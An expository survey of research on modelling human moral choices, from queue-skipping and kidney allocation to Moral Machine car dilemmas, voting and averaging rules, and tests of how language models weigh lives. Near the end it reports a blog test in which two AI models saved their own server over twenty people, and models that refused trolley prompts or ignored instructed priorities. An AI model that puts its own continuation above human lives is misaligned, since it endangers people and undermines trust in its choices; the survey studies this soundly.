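Awad and colleagues recruited 407 people on Mechanical Turk for their study of queueing and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each person read short stories and judged whether it was acceptable to skip the queue. The 25 stories were set at a deli, a bathroom or an airport security line. In one, a customer has dropped a spoon and wants another. In others, a diabetic customer urgently needs sugar, or a traveller's flight leaves in 20 minutes.

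Participants also estimated how much better or worse off skipping the queue would make the person doing it, the people at the front, middle and end, and everyone in the queue combined. They also judged how things would go if everyone in that situation skipped the queue. Of all these answers, this last judgement correlated most strongly with whether people found skipping acceptable. The benefit to the person skipping had no clear influence.

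The share of participants who approved varied gradually from story to story. Awad and colleagues treat this as a first hint that people were not using a simple rule such as "never skip the queue", or "skip only if you don't want what the others are queueing for". It does rule out that everyone applied the same simple rule in the same way. But the answers were yes or no, so the average could also vary gradually if each person had a sharp rule but people disagreed about where the exceptions begin.

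The researchers extended CP-nets to represent two routes to a judgement. In their "scenario-evaluation-preference network", or SEP-net, a judgement can depend directly on the situation, as when John refuses anyone at an airport. It can also depend on estimates of the consequences, which also depend on the situation. One of these estimates is the effect on everyone in the queue, so the number of people affected can help to override a rule but does not always determine the judgement.

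In a short summary of the research, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) report that the better of two SEP-nets predicted 78.7% of judgements. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method based on decision trees, had the same accuracy, while a random forest reached 76.5% and a support vector machine 71.2%. The SEP-net has the advantages of training faster than XGBoost (22 milliseconds compared with 109) and having a structure that people can inspect, but its accuracy is not evidence that people reason in the way it describes.

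### Rules for choosing between kidney patients

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public, who imagined sitting on a hospital committee that decides who should get a kidney. Participants each compared three pairs of patients and talked through the reasons for their decisions. The patients differed in features such as the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list and number of dependents.

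Some participants described something close to a priority rule. One put years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were close. Others gave each patient points for favourable features and compared the totals, much as an additive rule does. Ten of the 20 participants used cut-offs or otherwise transformed a feature before using it. For example, one did not want to weigh the suffering of one child who loses a parent against that of two, and considered only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many.

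When every relevant feature favoured the same patient, participants decided quickly and their answers revealed little about which feature mattered most. Their priorities became clearer in difficult cases, where the features conflicted and some people wanted more information. Four of the 20 changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature should matter at all. The study had too few participants to show how common any of these strategies is, but it does show that people can approach the same choice in quite different ways.

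A rule that treats close values as ties can also produce circular preferences. For example, someone might prefer the patient who would gain more years of life, but prefer the one with more dependents when the gains differ by five years or less.

| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 16 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 2 |

B beats A and C beats B, both on dependents, but A beats C on years gained. No method that gives each patient a single score can reproduce these choices, because B would have to score higher than A, C higher than B, and A higher than C.

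Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, developed models that learn how a particular person handles each feature. In the first stage, the model learns an "editing rule" for each feature, which may ignore the feature, apply a cut-off, or give each extra unit less value than the one before. In the second stage, it combines the edited features with a fixed rule. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions about consistency, the first stage gives each option a score and the second depends only on the difference between the scores. If the features don't interact, the score is

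h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + h_d(x_d)

where h_i is the editing rule for feature i. These models are therefore still additive, but they add up edited features instead of the original values. A more general version lets the editing rule for one feature depend on the value of another. Both versions give every patient a score, so neither can represent the circular choices above.

Cousins and colleagues tested the models on kidney decisions from two studies by Boerstler and colleagues, with 15 and 40 participants. They fitted a separate model to each person. The new models predicted an average of 90% of decisions in both studies, compared with 90% and 89% for logistic regression. The gap was somewhat larger, 89% against 85%, for simulated people programmed to use cut-offs and similar shortcuts.

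The models may still describe individuals better. For one participant, the difference between no dependents and one mattered much more than that between one and two, and years of life gained mattered only when the patient had no dependents. Logistic regression missed both patterns, yet its accuracy for this person was 76%, against 78% for the new model. If someone similarly distinguished only between one life and more than one, the effect on predictive accuracy might be barely noticeable.

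### Dilemmas that would tell the rules apart

Sometimes two kinds of rule make the same choices in every case an experiment can present, so more data from that experiment cannot separate them. Suppose an additive rule gives a group 5 points for crossing legally and 1 point for each person in it. If each group has between one and five people, their sizes differ by at most 4, so a group crossing legally always beats one that is not. If the signals do not distinguish the groups, the larger one wins. The law-first rule makes the same choices.

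The same method works for longer lists of priorities. If a group also gets 0.5 points when the car can save it without swerving, the rule makes the same choices as one that ranks groups by the law first, then number, then the car's course. Each weight is greater than the most that all the lower priorities could add up to, just as the hundreds digit decides which of two three-digit numbers is larger unless both have the same one. A designer can write any priority rule in this form if each feature has finitely many possible values.

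To separate the rules, researchers need dilemmas outside the range in which they agree.

| Dilemma | Choices |
|---|---|
| Save one person on green or seven on red | The law-first rule saves the one. The additive rule above saves the seven, by 7 points to 6. |
| Swerve into four people to save five, and separately, swerve into one to save four | A ban that lifts when five would die permits only the first swerve. An additive rule with a fixed penalty for swerving can't make only the first. |
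| Kill one person for certain, or give four people a 5% chance of survival each | Minimising expected deaths means killing the one. Leximin protects that person and endangers the four. |
| Save four people or three, when everything except number favours the three | A number-first rule saves the four. An additive rule saves the three if the other features together outweigh one life. |

The first of these tests can rule out a strict law-first rule but cannot confirm one. Someone who saves the seven is not following such a rule, at least in that choice, but someone who saves the one may simply give the law a weight of 50. Even a person who saved one law-abiding pedestrian over a hundred crossing on red might choose differently at a thousand. Researchers can only establish that this person values the law above a certain number of lives. That may be enough for a car, which will never have to choose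 between groups of unlimited size.

How often people choose each side could help distinguish the two rules even when the groups are small. With the logistic formula and the weights above, an additive rule predicts that someone will save one person crossing on green over one crossing on red 99% of the time, but over five crossing on red only 73% of the time. A person who followed the law-first rule with occasional random slips would be equally consistent in both dilemmas. Researchers would have to give the same person similar dilemmas many times, because a falling percentage across a whole population could just mean that people switch sides at different group sizes.

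## How many people's rules are merged into one

People judge a self-driving car's accidents by many different choice rules, but the car can follow only one. Researchers who merge these rules usually assume that all of them are additive. They represent each person by a list of weights, called a preference vector, and average the lists to get a single additive rule. This is easy to compute, but the averaged rule can save a group that most of the people whose weights were averaged would have let die.

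### From 1.3 million voters to one rule

The first publication to use the Moral Machine data was *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, in which Noothigattu and colleagues built a rule that a car could apply in a fraction of a second. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Collect. Each voter compares pairs of outcomes. The Moral Machine supplied about 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million voters.
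2. Learn. A program fits a preference vector β to each voter's answers.
3. Summarize. The program averages all the vectors into one.
4. Aggregate. When the car faces a dilemma, it uses the averaged vector to work out how an electorate would rank the options, and applies a voting rule to those rankings.

The second step assumes that a voter's view of an option varies a little from one moment to the next. The utility of an option with features x is the weighted sum β·x plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with variance ½. The probability that the voter picks x over z is then

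P(x over z) = Φ(β·x − β·z)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 84%, and a difference of 2 gives 98%. This is the Thurstone-Mosteller model. It differs from the logistic formula that Agrawal and colleagues used mainly in the assumed shape of the errors.

The third step saves time, because a car with failed brakes cannot consult 1.3 million models before it has to act. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, of all single summaries, the plain average has utilities closest to the mean of the voters' utilities, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard statistical distance. They intend the fourth step as a last resort, for when the car cannot avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it.

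Nobody knows what 1.3 million people would jointly choose in a new dilemma, so the researchers tested the system against a benchmark built from the fitted models. They drew a voter at random, drew a ranking of the options from that voter's model, repeated this many times, and counted the rankings as votes under the Borda rule. The averaged rule picked the same winner as this vote in 98.2% of test dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. Averaging the models therefore rarely changes the option they would choose by voting, but the test does not show whether the models describe the voters correctly.

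### Why every reasonable voting rule agrees

Voting rules often disagree with one another, so a designer who wants cars to "vote" would seem to need a reason for preferring one rule to the rest. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that in their system the choice hardly matters. Their theorem covers voting rules with three properties:

- An anonymous rule treats all voters alike.
- A neutral rule treats all options alike.
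- Under a monotonic rule, moving a winning option up in some rankings cannot make it lose, and cannot turn a losing option into a winner.

Most familiar voting rules, including plurality and Borda, are anonymous, neutral and monotonic. If the rankings come from a Thurstone-Mosteller model, or from the similar Plackett-Luce model, which corresponds to the logistic formula, every such rule selects the option with the highest mean utility, alone or in a tie for first place. The car can therefore choose that option without running an election.

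The proof depends on a relation called swap-dominance. Option a swap-dominates option b if every ranking that puts a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b switched. With three options, this means that a-b-c is at least as common as b-a-c, a-c-b as b-c-a, and c-a-b as c-b-a. In the averaged model, all the random errors have the same spread, so an option with a higher mean utility always swap-dominates one with a lower mean.

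An example with two options shows why a reasonable rule must respect this relation. Suppose that 60% of rankings put a first, 40% put b first, and a rule picks b. If b is then moved to the top in a third of the rankings that put a first, b leads by 60% to 40%, and by monotonicity it still wins. But the new election is the old one with the names exchanged, so by neutrality a must win. A rule that picks b in the original election therefore cannot satisfy both monotonicity and neutrality.

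Noothigattu and colleagues also want choices to be stable, meaning that removing some options should not change the choice among the rest if one of the winners is still available. Plurality can fail this test. In one example, 35% of rankings are a-b-c, 35% are b-a-c, and 10% each are c-a-b, a-c-b and b-c-a. With all three options available, a and b tie for first place with 45% each. If c is removed, a wins by 55% to 45%. Borda is stable when the rankings come from a Thurstone-Mosteller model, as is Copeland's rule, which counts how many others each option beats head to head.

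*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) extends the theorem to two weaker notions of dominance. An option dominates another by pairwise majority if at least as many voters prefer it as prefer the other. It dominates by position if, for every k, at least as many voters place it among their top k. These notions can conflict. Suppose four voters rank the options a-b-c, two rank them b-a-c, three b-c-a and two c-a-b. Option a beats b by six votes to five, but more voters put b first (five against four) and more put b in their top two (nine against eight).

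Fioravanti and colleagues show that such conflicts disappear when the random utilities follow one of several common distributions, including the normal. The same option then wins under both notions and under swap-dominance, and they think this agreement justifies choosing it.

This justification is weaker than it looks, because the system averages the voters into one model before the "vote" and then draws the ballots at random from that model. The ballots differ only as one indecisive person's answers might differ from day to day, so it is unsurprising that reasonable voting rules agree on them. Real voters who disagree systematically, like the eleven above, may not produce ballots with this pattern. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a designer could keep several summary models instead of one, but acknowledge that their theorem would not apply to the mixture.

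### Averaging against majority voting

A version of the running case without swerving illustrates the effect averaging can have. Its only features are how many people an option saves and whether they are crossing legally. One voter considers only the number of lives, with a weight of 1 on number and 0 on law. Two other voters each put a weight of 0.4 on number and 0.6 on law.

| Rule | Weight on number | Weight on law | Score for saving the three on red | Score for saving the two on green | Saves |
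|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | The three |
| Second voter | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | The two |
| Third voter | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | The two |
| Averaged rule | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | The three |

A majority would save the two lawful pedestrians, but the averaged rule saves the three because the first voter favours them by 1, while the others favour the two by only 0.2 each. This is consistent with the theorem, even though majority voting is anonymous, neutral and monotonic, because the theorem applies to rankings drawn from the averaged model, and 58% of those would put saving the three first.

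The 98.2% test would not have flagged this case. Under the Thurstone-Mosteller model, the first voter saves the three with probability 84% and the other two do so with probability 42% each. A ranking drawn from a random voter's model therefore favours the three 56% of the time, so the benchmark agrees with the average. Like the average, the benchmark gives more influence to voters whose scores are further apart, but it caps that influence at one full vote. This cap can make the two methods disagree. If three voters favour one option by 0.5 and a fourth favours the other by 2, the average sides with the fourth, while the benchmark gives that voter's option only 48% of the vote. The high agreement rate therefore does not measure how often the averaged rule would match a plain majority in which each person casts one definite vote.

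Averaging can favour a minority with strong preferences. In the three-judge example near the start, one judge who cared strongly about the traffic light outweighed two who counted lives. But averaging also tends to strengthen considerations that people share relative to those that divide them. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) illustrates preference vectors with two people who both want fewer deaths but disagree about whether to sacrifice passengers or pedestrians. Suppose everyone in a population gives 1 point per life, but half add 2 points to the total for the people in the car and half subtract 2 points from it. The opposing weights cancel, and the average is the life-counting rule, which nobody in the population follows.

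Something similar could well happen with the Moral Machine data. Respondents in all 130 countries studied favoured the larger group on average, but people seem much more divided about swerving. If so, a car with averaged weights would base its choices more exclusively on the number of lives than would most of the people whose judgements it was trained on.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the problem of scale

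Averaging the vectors is the same as averaging the scores. For N voters with vectors β₁ to β_N, the averaged rule gives option x the score

(β₁·x + β₂·x + … + β_N·x) / N

and the option with the highest average score also has the highest total. The procedure is therefore utilitarian in the second sense, because it sums over judges.

The best-known argument for adding up people's utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, Harsanyi (1955) derived a weighted sum from conditions that do not mention sums at all. Applied to a car and its judges, there are three. Every judge ranks gambles by their expected utility. The car's rule does so too. And whenever all the judges are indifferent between two gambles, the car is indifferent as well. Then the car's score for any option must be

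W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + a_Nu_N + b

where uᵢ is judge i's utility for the option, aᵢ is the weight that the judge receives, and b is a constant.

By the third condition, two gambles that have the same utility for every judge must have the same score for the car, so the car's score depends only on the judges' utilities. By the first two conditions, a coin toss between two options has a value halfway between theirs, both for every judge and for the car. Other odds work the same way, with the value weighted by the odds. Because the car's score depends only on the judges' utilities and mixes in the same proportions as they do, it must be a weighted sum of them plus a constant. If the third condition also requires the car to prefer an option whenever some judges do and none objects, the weights can all be positive.

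This does not settle what the weights should be. Multiplying a person's utilities by 3 changes none of that person's choices, but it triples their influence on an equally weighted sum. If the second and third voters in the running case had weights of 1.2 and 1.8, they would make the same choices as before, but the average would become 1.13 on number and 1.2 on law, and the car would save the two lawful pedestrians. Equal weights mean equal influence only if we can compare one person's scale with another's. Harsanyi held that how much we know about the individuals determines whether the weights have an objective basis or depend on value judgements.

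In the Thurstone-Mosteller model, weights are scaled relative to the random error, so larger weights mean more consistent answers. For example, tripling the second voter's weights would raise the probability of saving the two from 58% to 73%. Averaging people's weights therefore gives consistent people more influence. Their consistency may reflect conviction, but it can also arise because they follow a very simple rule, paid more attention, or happened to see easy dilemmas.

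With so few answers per voter, the scale may not even measure consistency. When a program fits 23 weights to 14 comparisons, it can usually find weights that predict every answer correctly. Doubling all of those weights then makes the recorded answers more probable still, and so does doubling them again. The length of the vector depends on where the program stops. Noothigattu and colleagues describe no step that puts the vectors on a common scale before averaging, so some voters may have had far more influence than others for reasons unconnected with their moral views. (The redundant total among the 23 features, by contrast, affects how one reads the weights but not what the car does.)

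Scholars dispute whether Harsanyi's theorem supports utilitarianism. The economist Amartya Sen regarded it as a theorem about how to represent preferences, with little ethical significance. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses what the philosopher John Broome calls "the standard objection", that the utility numbers may have no connection with well-being. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) answer Sen by starting from a utilitarian ranking of riskless options by the sum of individual utilities. They prove that an observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must evaluate options by a weighted version of that sum.

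This reply is a good defence of someone who already has a measure of well-being to add up, but a much weaker defence of someone who averages Moral Machine vectors. Those vectors do not measure well-being, and they come from a survey that included no choices between gambles.

### Learning each person's weights from a group

One remedy for thin data is to ask each person more questions. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food, where the voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many of them answered up to 100 comparisons, and the models fitted to their answers predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. Asking that many questions is much less practical with a million website visitors than with a few dozen people who have a stake in the outcome.

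Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, instead use the answers of other people in the same group, such as a country, to fill the gaps. They describe each outcome by a list of 24 entries, which includes a count for each of the twenty characters. An 18 × 24 matrix of zeros and ones converts the list into 18 more abstract features. Two elderly men and an elderly woman, for example, give the feature "old" a value of 3. If Θ is the list of counts, A the matrix and w a person's weights, the utility of the outcome is

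u = w·(AΘ)

The model gives no separate weight to the number of people saved. The number matters only because each extra person adds to the counts, and a second elderly man adds exactly as much as the first. The model therefore cannot represent the finding that the first extra life changes more answers than later ones.

Crossing on red is also coded as a count, with three pedestrians on red giving that entry a value of 3. The penalty for breaking the law thus apparently grows with the size of the group, whereas Agrawal and colleagues subtract a fixed amount per group. If each adult adds 1 point and each person on red subtracts 0.4, then in the running case saving the three scores 1.8 and saving the two scores 2, but saving four people on red would score 2.4. If the penalty were more than 1 point per person, each additional person on red would lower the score, so no number of them could outweigh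 the two on green. An additive rule can therefore give the law absolute priority in this kind of dilemma, depending on how the researcher codes crossing on red.

The group enters through the assumption that Sivill questioned, a normal distribution for person i's weights:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

where w_g is the average for the group, which Kim and colleagues call the group norm, and Σ_g describes how much members differ and which of their weights tend to go together. Someone who places a high value on babies probably places a high value on pregnant women too, so an answer about one is evidence about the other. The model estimates the individual weights and the group norm at the same time.

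To test the model, Kim and colleagues selected 10,000 people who had completed a session and drew samples of 4 to 128 of them. They fitted the model to each sampled person's first eight judgements and used it to predict the remaining five. They compared it with three simpler models: one set of character weights for everyone, one set of abstract weights for everyone, and separate weights for each person with nothing linking them. The full model became steadily more accurate as the sample grew. The model with separate weights did not improve, because it doesn't use one person's judgements to predict another's. The full model did better than both that model and the one with shared abstract weights, which suggests that people's values differ but are similar enough for the group's judgements to help predict an individual's.

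In a further check on 22,451 judgements from 1,727 Americans, people took longer over dilemmas that the model placed near 50-50. This is some evidence that the model captures which dilemmas people find hard, though a model that works quite differently could produce the same pattern.

The group assumption helps with merging because it keeps individual weights from growing without limit when a few answers happen to fit perfectly. But it also pulls the weights of people with unusual views towards the norm before any merging happens. If a country contains two opposed camps, the norm lies between them and may not describe anyone. Sivill found signs that the original assumptions were too tight, since the model predicted driving-simulator data better when it allowed people to differ more widely from the norm. It was most accurate, at 85.5%, when Sivill centred each participant's weights halfway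 between the group norm and that participant's own answers to general ethical questions, although the results varied a lot between subsets of the data.

Kim and colleagues refer to the averaging method of Noothigattu and colleagues for turning the weights into a collective decision, and do not propose a method of their own. They say the averaging method "ensures global utility maximization", but it does so only for the voters' fitted utilities.

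### How often a minority gets its way

Feffer and colleagues ask how often averaging people's preferences produces the minority's choice. In their model, a majority shares one preference vector and a minority shares another, both of length 1. They assume the feature differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction. Two groups whose vectors are θ degrees apart then disagree about θ/180 of all pairs of options.

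If the minority makes up a share α of the population, the averaged vector points in a direction between the two. Its angle φ from the majority's vector is given by

tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ)

The averaged rule differs from the majority's choice in φ/180 of all pairs, and in each of these it matches the minority's choice. The two groups disagree on θ/180 of all pairs, so the averaged rule matches the minority in φ/θ of their disagreements. For a 30% minority whose rule is 90 degrees from the majority's, tan φ = 0.3/0.7, so φ is 23.2 degrees and the share is 23.2/90, or 26%. At 150 degrees, tan φ = 0.15/0.44, so φ is 18.8 degrees and the share is 18.8/150, or 12.5%.

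| Angle between the two vectors | Share of choices in dispute | Angle between the average and the majority | Disputes won by a 30% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 17.0° | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 25.3° | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 12.5% |

The minority always wins less than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the two groups disagree more. The shortfall is small when the disagreements are mild, but a minority that disagrees with the majority about almost everything wins very little.

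A majority vote on every dilemma would be worse for minorities than averaging, although the article's title suggests that averaging is especially bad for them. In this model, a minority would lose every dispute under majority vote. The model predicts that averaging gives a minority less than its proportional share of disputes, but this depends on the vectors having equal length. In the running case, the first voter is a third of the electorate. With the weights as given, that voter would win 40% of disputes under the assumptions of Feffer and colleagues, because the vector (1, 0) is longer than (0.4, 0.6). If all three vectors had length 1, the figure would be 32%, slightly less than the voter's share of the electorate.

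Real dilemmas do not vary equally in every direction, and real groups are not uniform, so the exact percentages would not apply to an actual car. Feffer and colleagues use uniform groups as a deliberate simplification and argue that the problem would not disappear if the groups were not uniform.

### Strategic reporting

The results so far assume that each group reports its view honestly. Feffer and colleagues also consider what happens if each group can report any vector of length 1 and wants the average to be as close as possible to its true vector. They prove that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can always make the average match its own true vector exactly by exaggerating its view away from the minority's report.

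Suppose 70% of people care only about number and 30% care only about the law, so their vectors are 90 degrees apart. If both groups report honestly, the averaged weights are 0.7 on number and 0.3 on law, and the car favours lawful pedestrians when the groups of pedestrians are the same size. But the majority can do better by reporting 0.90 on number and −0.43 on law, as if it preferred to save people who cross illegally. The weights on law then cancel, 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1 ≈ 0, and the car ignores the traffic light. Neither group can gain by changing its report alone, so this is an equilibrium.

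In every equilibrium of this kind, the majority wins all the disputes. There is no equilibrium when the groups' true vectors are nearly opposed, because one group always has a reason to change its report in response to the other. A minority can turn the average by at most arcsin(α/(1 − α)) away from the majority's report, which is 25.4 degrees when α is 30%. At that share, there is no equilibrium if the true vectors are 154.6 degrees apart or more. The range of angles with no equilibrium is wider when the groups are closer in size.

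Feffer and colleagues argue informally that people could answer strategically without conspiring, provided they know how large the groups are and which way the average points. Visitors to the Moral Machine probably had little reason to do so, since they were answering dilemmas on a website and no manufacturer had promised to use the results. That would change if a government announced that it would use the next survey to program the country's cars. A campaign could then tell its supporters how to answer, and answering with perfect consistency would increase their influence in a system that does not fix the length of the vectors.

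### Medians, random choice and egalitarian rules

One alternative is to take the median of each weight separately. In the running case, the median weight on number is 0.4 and the median on law is 0.6, so the car saves the two lawful pedestrians, as a majority would. Extreme reports affect a median less than an average. In the two-group model of Feffer and colleagues, nobody has a reason to lie under this rule, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Another version, the geometric median, picks the vector of weights with the smallest total distance to the reported vectors, but people can sometimes gain by misreporting their weights.

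Random dictatorship picks one person at random and uses that person's vector. No one can gain by lying, because a person's report matters only if that person is chosen, and then they would want it to be accurate. A 30% minority wins 30% of disputes on average. But economists have called the method unattractive because it leaves so much to chance and ignores everyone except the person chosen. For cars, it is also hard to decide when to draw. A single draw would apply one person's rule to every vehicle, while a new draw for each accident would mean that two identical cars in identical situations might kill different people.

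*Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) starts from a different idea of fairness to the judges. Each judge answers a set of yes-or-no questions, and the distance between a judge and a collective verdict is the number of questions on which they differ. A verdict satisfies the maximin property if no other permissible verdict has a smaller distance to its own most distant judge. Leben applied the same principle to the people in danger. The two uses are independent, so a car could combine the judges' opinions by maximin and still end up with a rule that only counts lives.

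Suppose two camps disagree about ten dilemmas. Maximin minimizes the most distant judge's disagreement with the verdict, so it sides with each camp in five of them. The sizes of the camps make no difference, so one dissenter has as much influence as a million people who agree with each other. A single dilemma can't be split, and maximin gives a tie in the running case. The table compares the procedures for a 30% minority whose vector is 90 degrees from the majority's.

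| Procedure | Disputes won by the minority |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each dilemma | None |
| Median of each weight | None |
| Averaging, with strategic reports | None |
| Averaging, with honest reports | 26% |
| Random dictatorship | 30% on average |
| Maximin over judges | 50%, if an even split is permissible |

Botan and colleagues also define an equity property, which requires the gap between the most and least satisfied judges to be as small as possible. It can conflict with maximin. In one of their examples, one permissible verdict differs from the first judge on one question and from the second on three, while another differs from each judge on four. Maximin selects the first verdict, while equity selects the second because it is equally far from both judges, even though it is worse for each of them. Equity might suit the teacher in one of their illustrations, who is choosing toys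 for children who envy one another, but it is hard to see why anyone would want it for a self-driving car.

A procedure with either property cannot always follow a consistent majority. It also cannot be strategyproof, which would mean that nobody could gain by misreporting their views. Switching from averaging to an egalitarian procedure would give small groups more protection, but people might still gain by exaggerating their views.

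## How language models weigh numbers of lives

The averaged rule that Noothigattu and colleagues built for cars is a list of weights that an engineer could read or change. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead has billions of parameters, none of them labelled as the value of a life, which it uses to calculate probabilities for the next words in a text. To find out how much the number of lives influences a model's choices, researchers have to describe dilemmas to it, record which group it saves, and estimate a weight from the answers, as Awad and colleagues did with people.

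Unlike the earlier choice rules, which use only the features of the options, a language model responds to the whole text, so two descriptions of the same accident can produce different answers. When that happens, no choice rule defined on those features can reproduce the model's behaviour, although researchers can still calculate an average effect for the number of lives.

### Distance from the human average

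*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, all now long out of date, on the car dilemmas. The abstract of *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* reports that the models broadly shared people's preference for saving more lives, but that their preferences often differed in strength from people's. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) then tested more models and found that bigger ones agreed more closely with people.

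Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended this to 75 configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters. (The same model counts as two configurations if it can run with and without extended reasoning.) Standard models answered 10,000 generated dilemmas, and reasoning models answered the first 5,000 of them. Takemoto calculated nine AMCEs for each configuration, one per feature, and measured their distance from the human averages:

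D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

where mₖ is the model's effect for feature k and hₖ is the human one.

Larger models made judgements closer to people's. The distance D was proportional to S^−0.10, where S is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large had a D about 21% smaller. Reasoning also reduced D, but by less in larger models. The fitted coefficients imply a reduction of about 30% at one billion parameters, 20% at ten billion and 9% at a hundred billion, with no benefit beyond roughly 500 billion. Nearly all of these models came out in 2024 and 2025, and the sizes of the proprietary ones are outside estimates, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

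Takemoto's article reports the combined distance and gives the nine separate effects in an online table. A model could move closer to people overall while moving further from them on the number of lives, so we can't infer from the combined distance that larger models are closer to people in how they weigh that number.

The score also makes the human average the target, so it penalises a model equally for weighing numbers too much or too little. The human effect for number is about 0.5. Suppose one model always saves the larger group and chooses at random when the groups are the same size, while another always chooses at random. Their effects for number are 1 and 0, so each is about 0.5 from the human effect. Their other eight effects are all about zero, so both models get the same score.

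The coin toss has a distance of at least 0.86, mostly because it lacks people's preferences for humans, larger groups and the young. A model that always kept the car on course, whoever was in the way, would do worse, with a distance of at least 1.27. On Takemoto's fitted line, the distance falls from about 1.4 at one billion parameters to 0.7 at one trillion. Part of this improvement may therefore come from larger models dropping fixed habits, such as always staying on course, and have little to do with how much weight they give an extra life.

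The worldwide average also hides differences between countries. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) gives Japan's effect for number as 0.374, the weakest of the 130 countries. A model that matched Japanese respondents perfectly would therefore score worse than one that matched the worldwide average. Takemoto acknowledges that the score measures agreement with one mostly Western average, not a universal standard, and that nobody has yet shown that a smaller distance from that average means better judgement in practice.

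### Trolley cases on newer models

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. In the switch case, all five models judged it permissible to divert the trolley and labelled their reasoning utilitarian. They disagreed about 21 of the scenarios, including versions of the footbridge case. Turning on a model's reasoning mode changed 1% to 9% of its verdicts, but 9% to 19% of the ethical theories it named.

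Gemini 3 Flash seems unusually likely to accept sacrificing one person for several. It labelled about 59% of its answers utilitarian, the highest share of the five models. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash accepted several sacrifices that other leading models rejected. A check of about 20 raw answers found that the model had not simply misread the rating scale.

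*CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small and medium-sized models on dilemmas in which saving five people means killing one. In the switch case, all ten pulled the lever in over 90% of runs. When saving the five meant pushing someone off a footbridge, nine of the ten left the person alone in more than half of runs, even when the prompt gave them a strict list of priorities that required the push. Most models also let five patients die rather than kill a healthy person for organs. An estimate based on the switch case alone would therefore greatly overstate how reliably these models save the larger number.

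Singh and colleagues blame safety training, in which models learn from human ratings to avoid output that looks harmful. This is plausible, but they did not compare models before and after such training. *The Ethical Decision Head* provides more direct evidence that human feedback can have this kind of effect, although it concerns a driving agent, not a language model. The researchers wanted the agent to minimise casualties, but after training with human feedback, it chose self-sacrifice over strict casualty minimisation in about half of the scenarios, because raters responded favourably to self-sacrifice. When the researchers removed the feedback and trained the agent directly, it could learn to minimise casualties.

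In the personal blog post *Jev Meets the Trolley Problem*, Landes (2026) tested 14 of the newest systems, most of them "decision models", which return a choice and a probability instead of text. Twelve pulled the lever in most of 24 wordings of the switch case. Landes then put twenty people on one track and the model's own server on the other, in 24 wordings and two orders, making 48 versions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna saved the people in all 48. The model Jev, which had passed the ordinary switch test, saved its server in 16, and another, Von, did so in 47.

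### Wording, refusals and dates

In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that an OpenAI reasoning model gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, and asked whether smarter models would be more utilitarian. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated their test on four older OpenAI models, using different wordings of the prompt. The original prompt named the trolley problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?", while another version described the situation in full. The table shows how often each model endorsed sacrificing one person to save five.

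| Model | Switch, original | Switch, described | Footbridge, original | Footbridge, described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 94% | 5% | 43% |

GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever in only 14% of its answers, but this may not reflect a moral objection, because 69% of the answers were refusals or failed to choose. When given a full description, it always chose to pull the lever. Nine days earlier, the same version of GPT-4o had endorsed pulling the lever 30% of the time on the prompt that later produced the 14% figure. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed the software around the model in the meantime.

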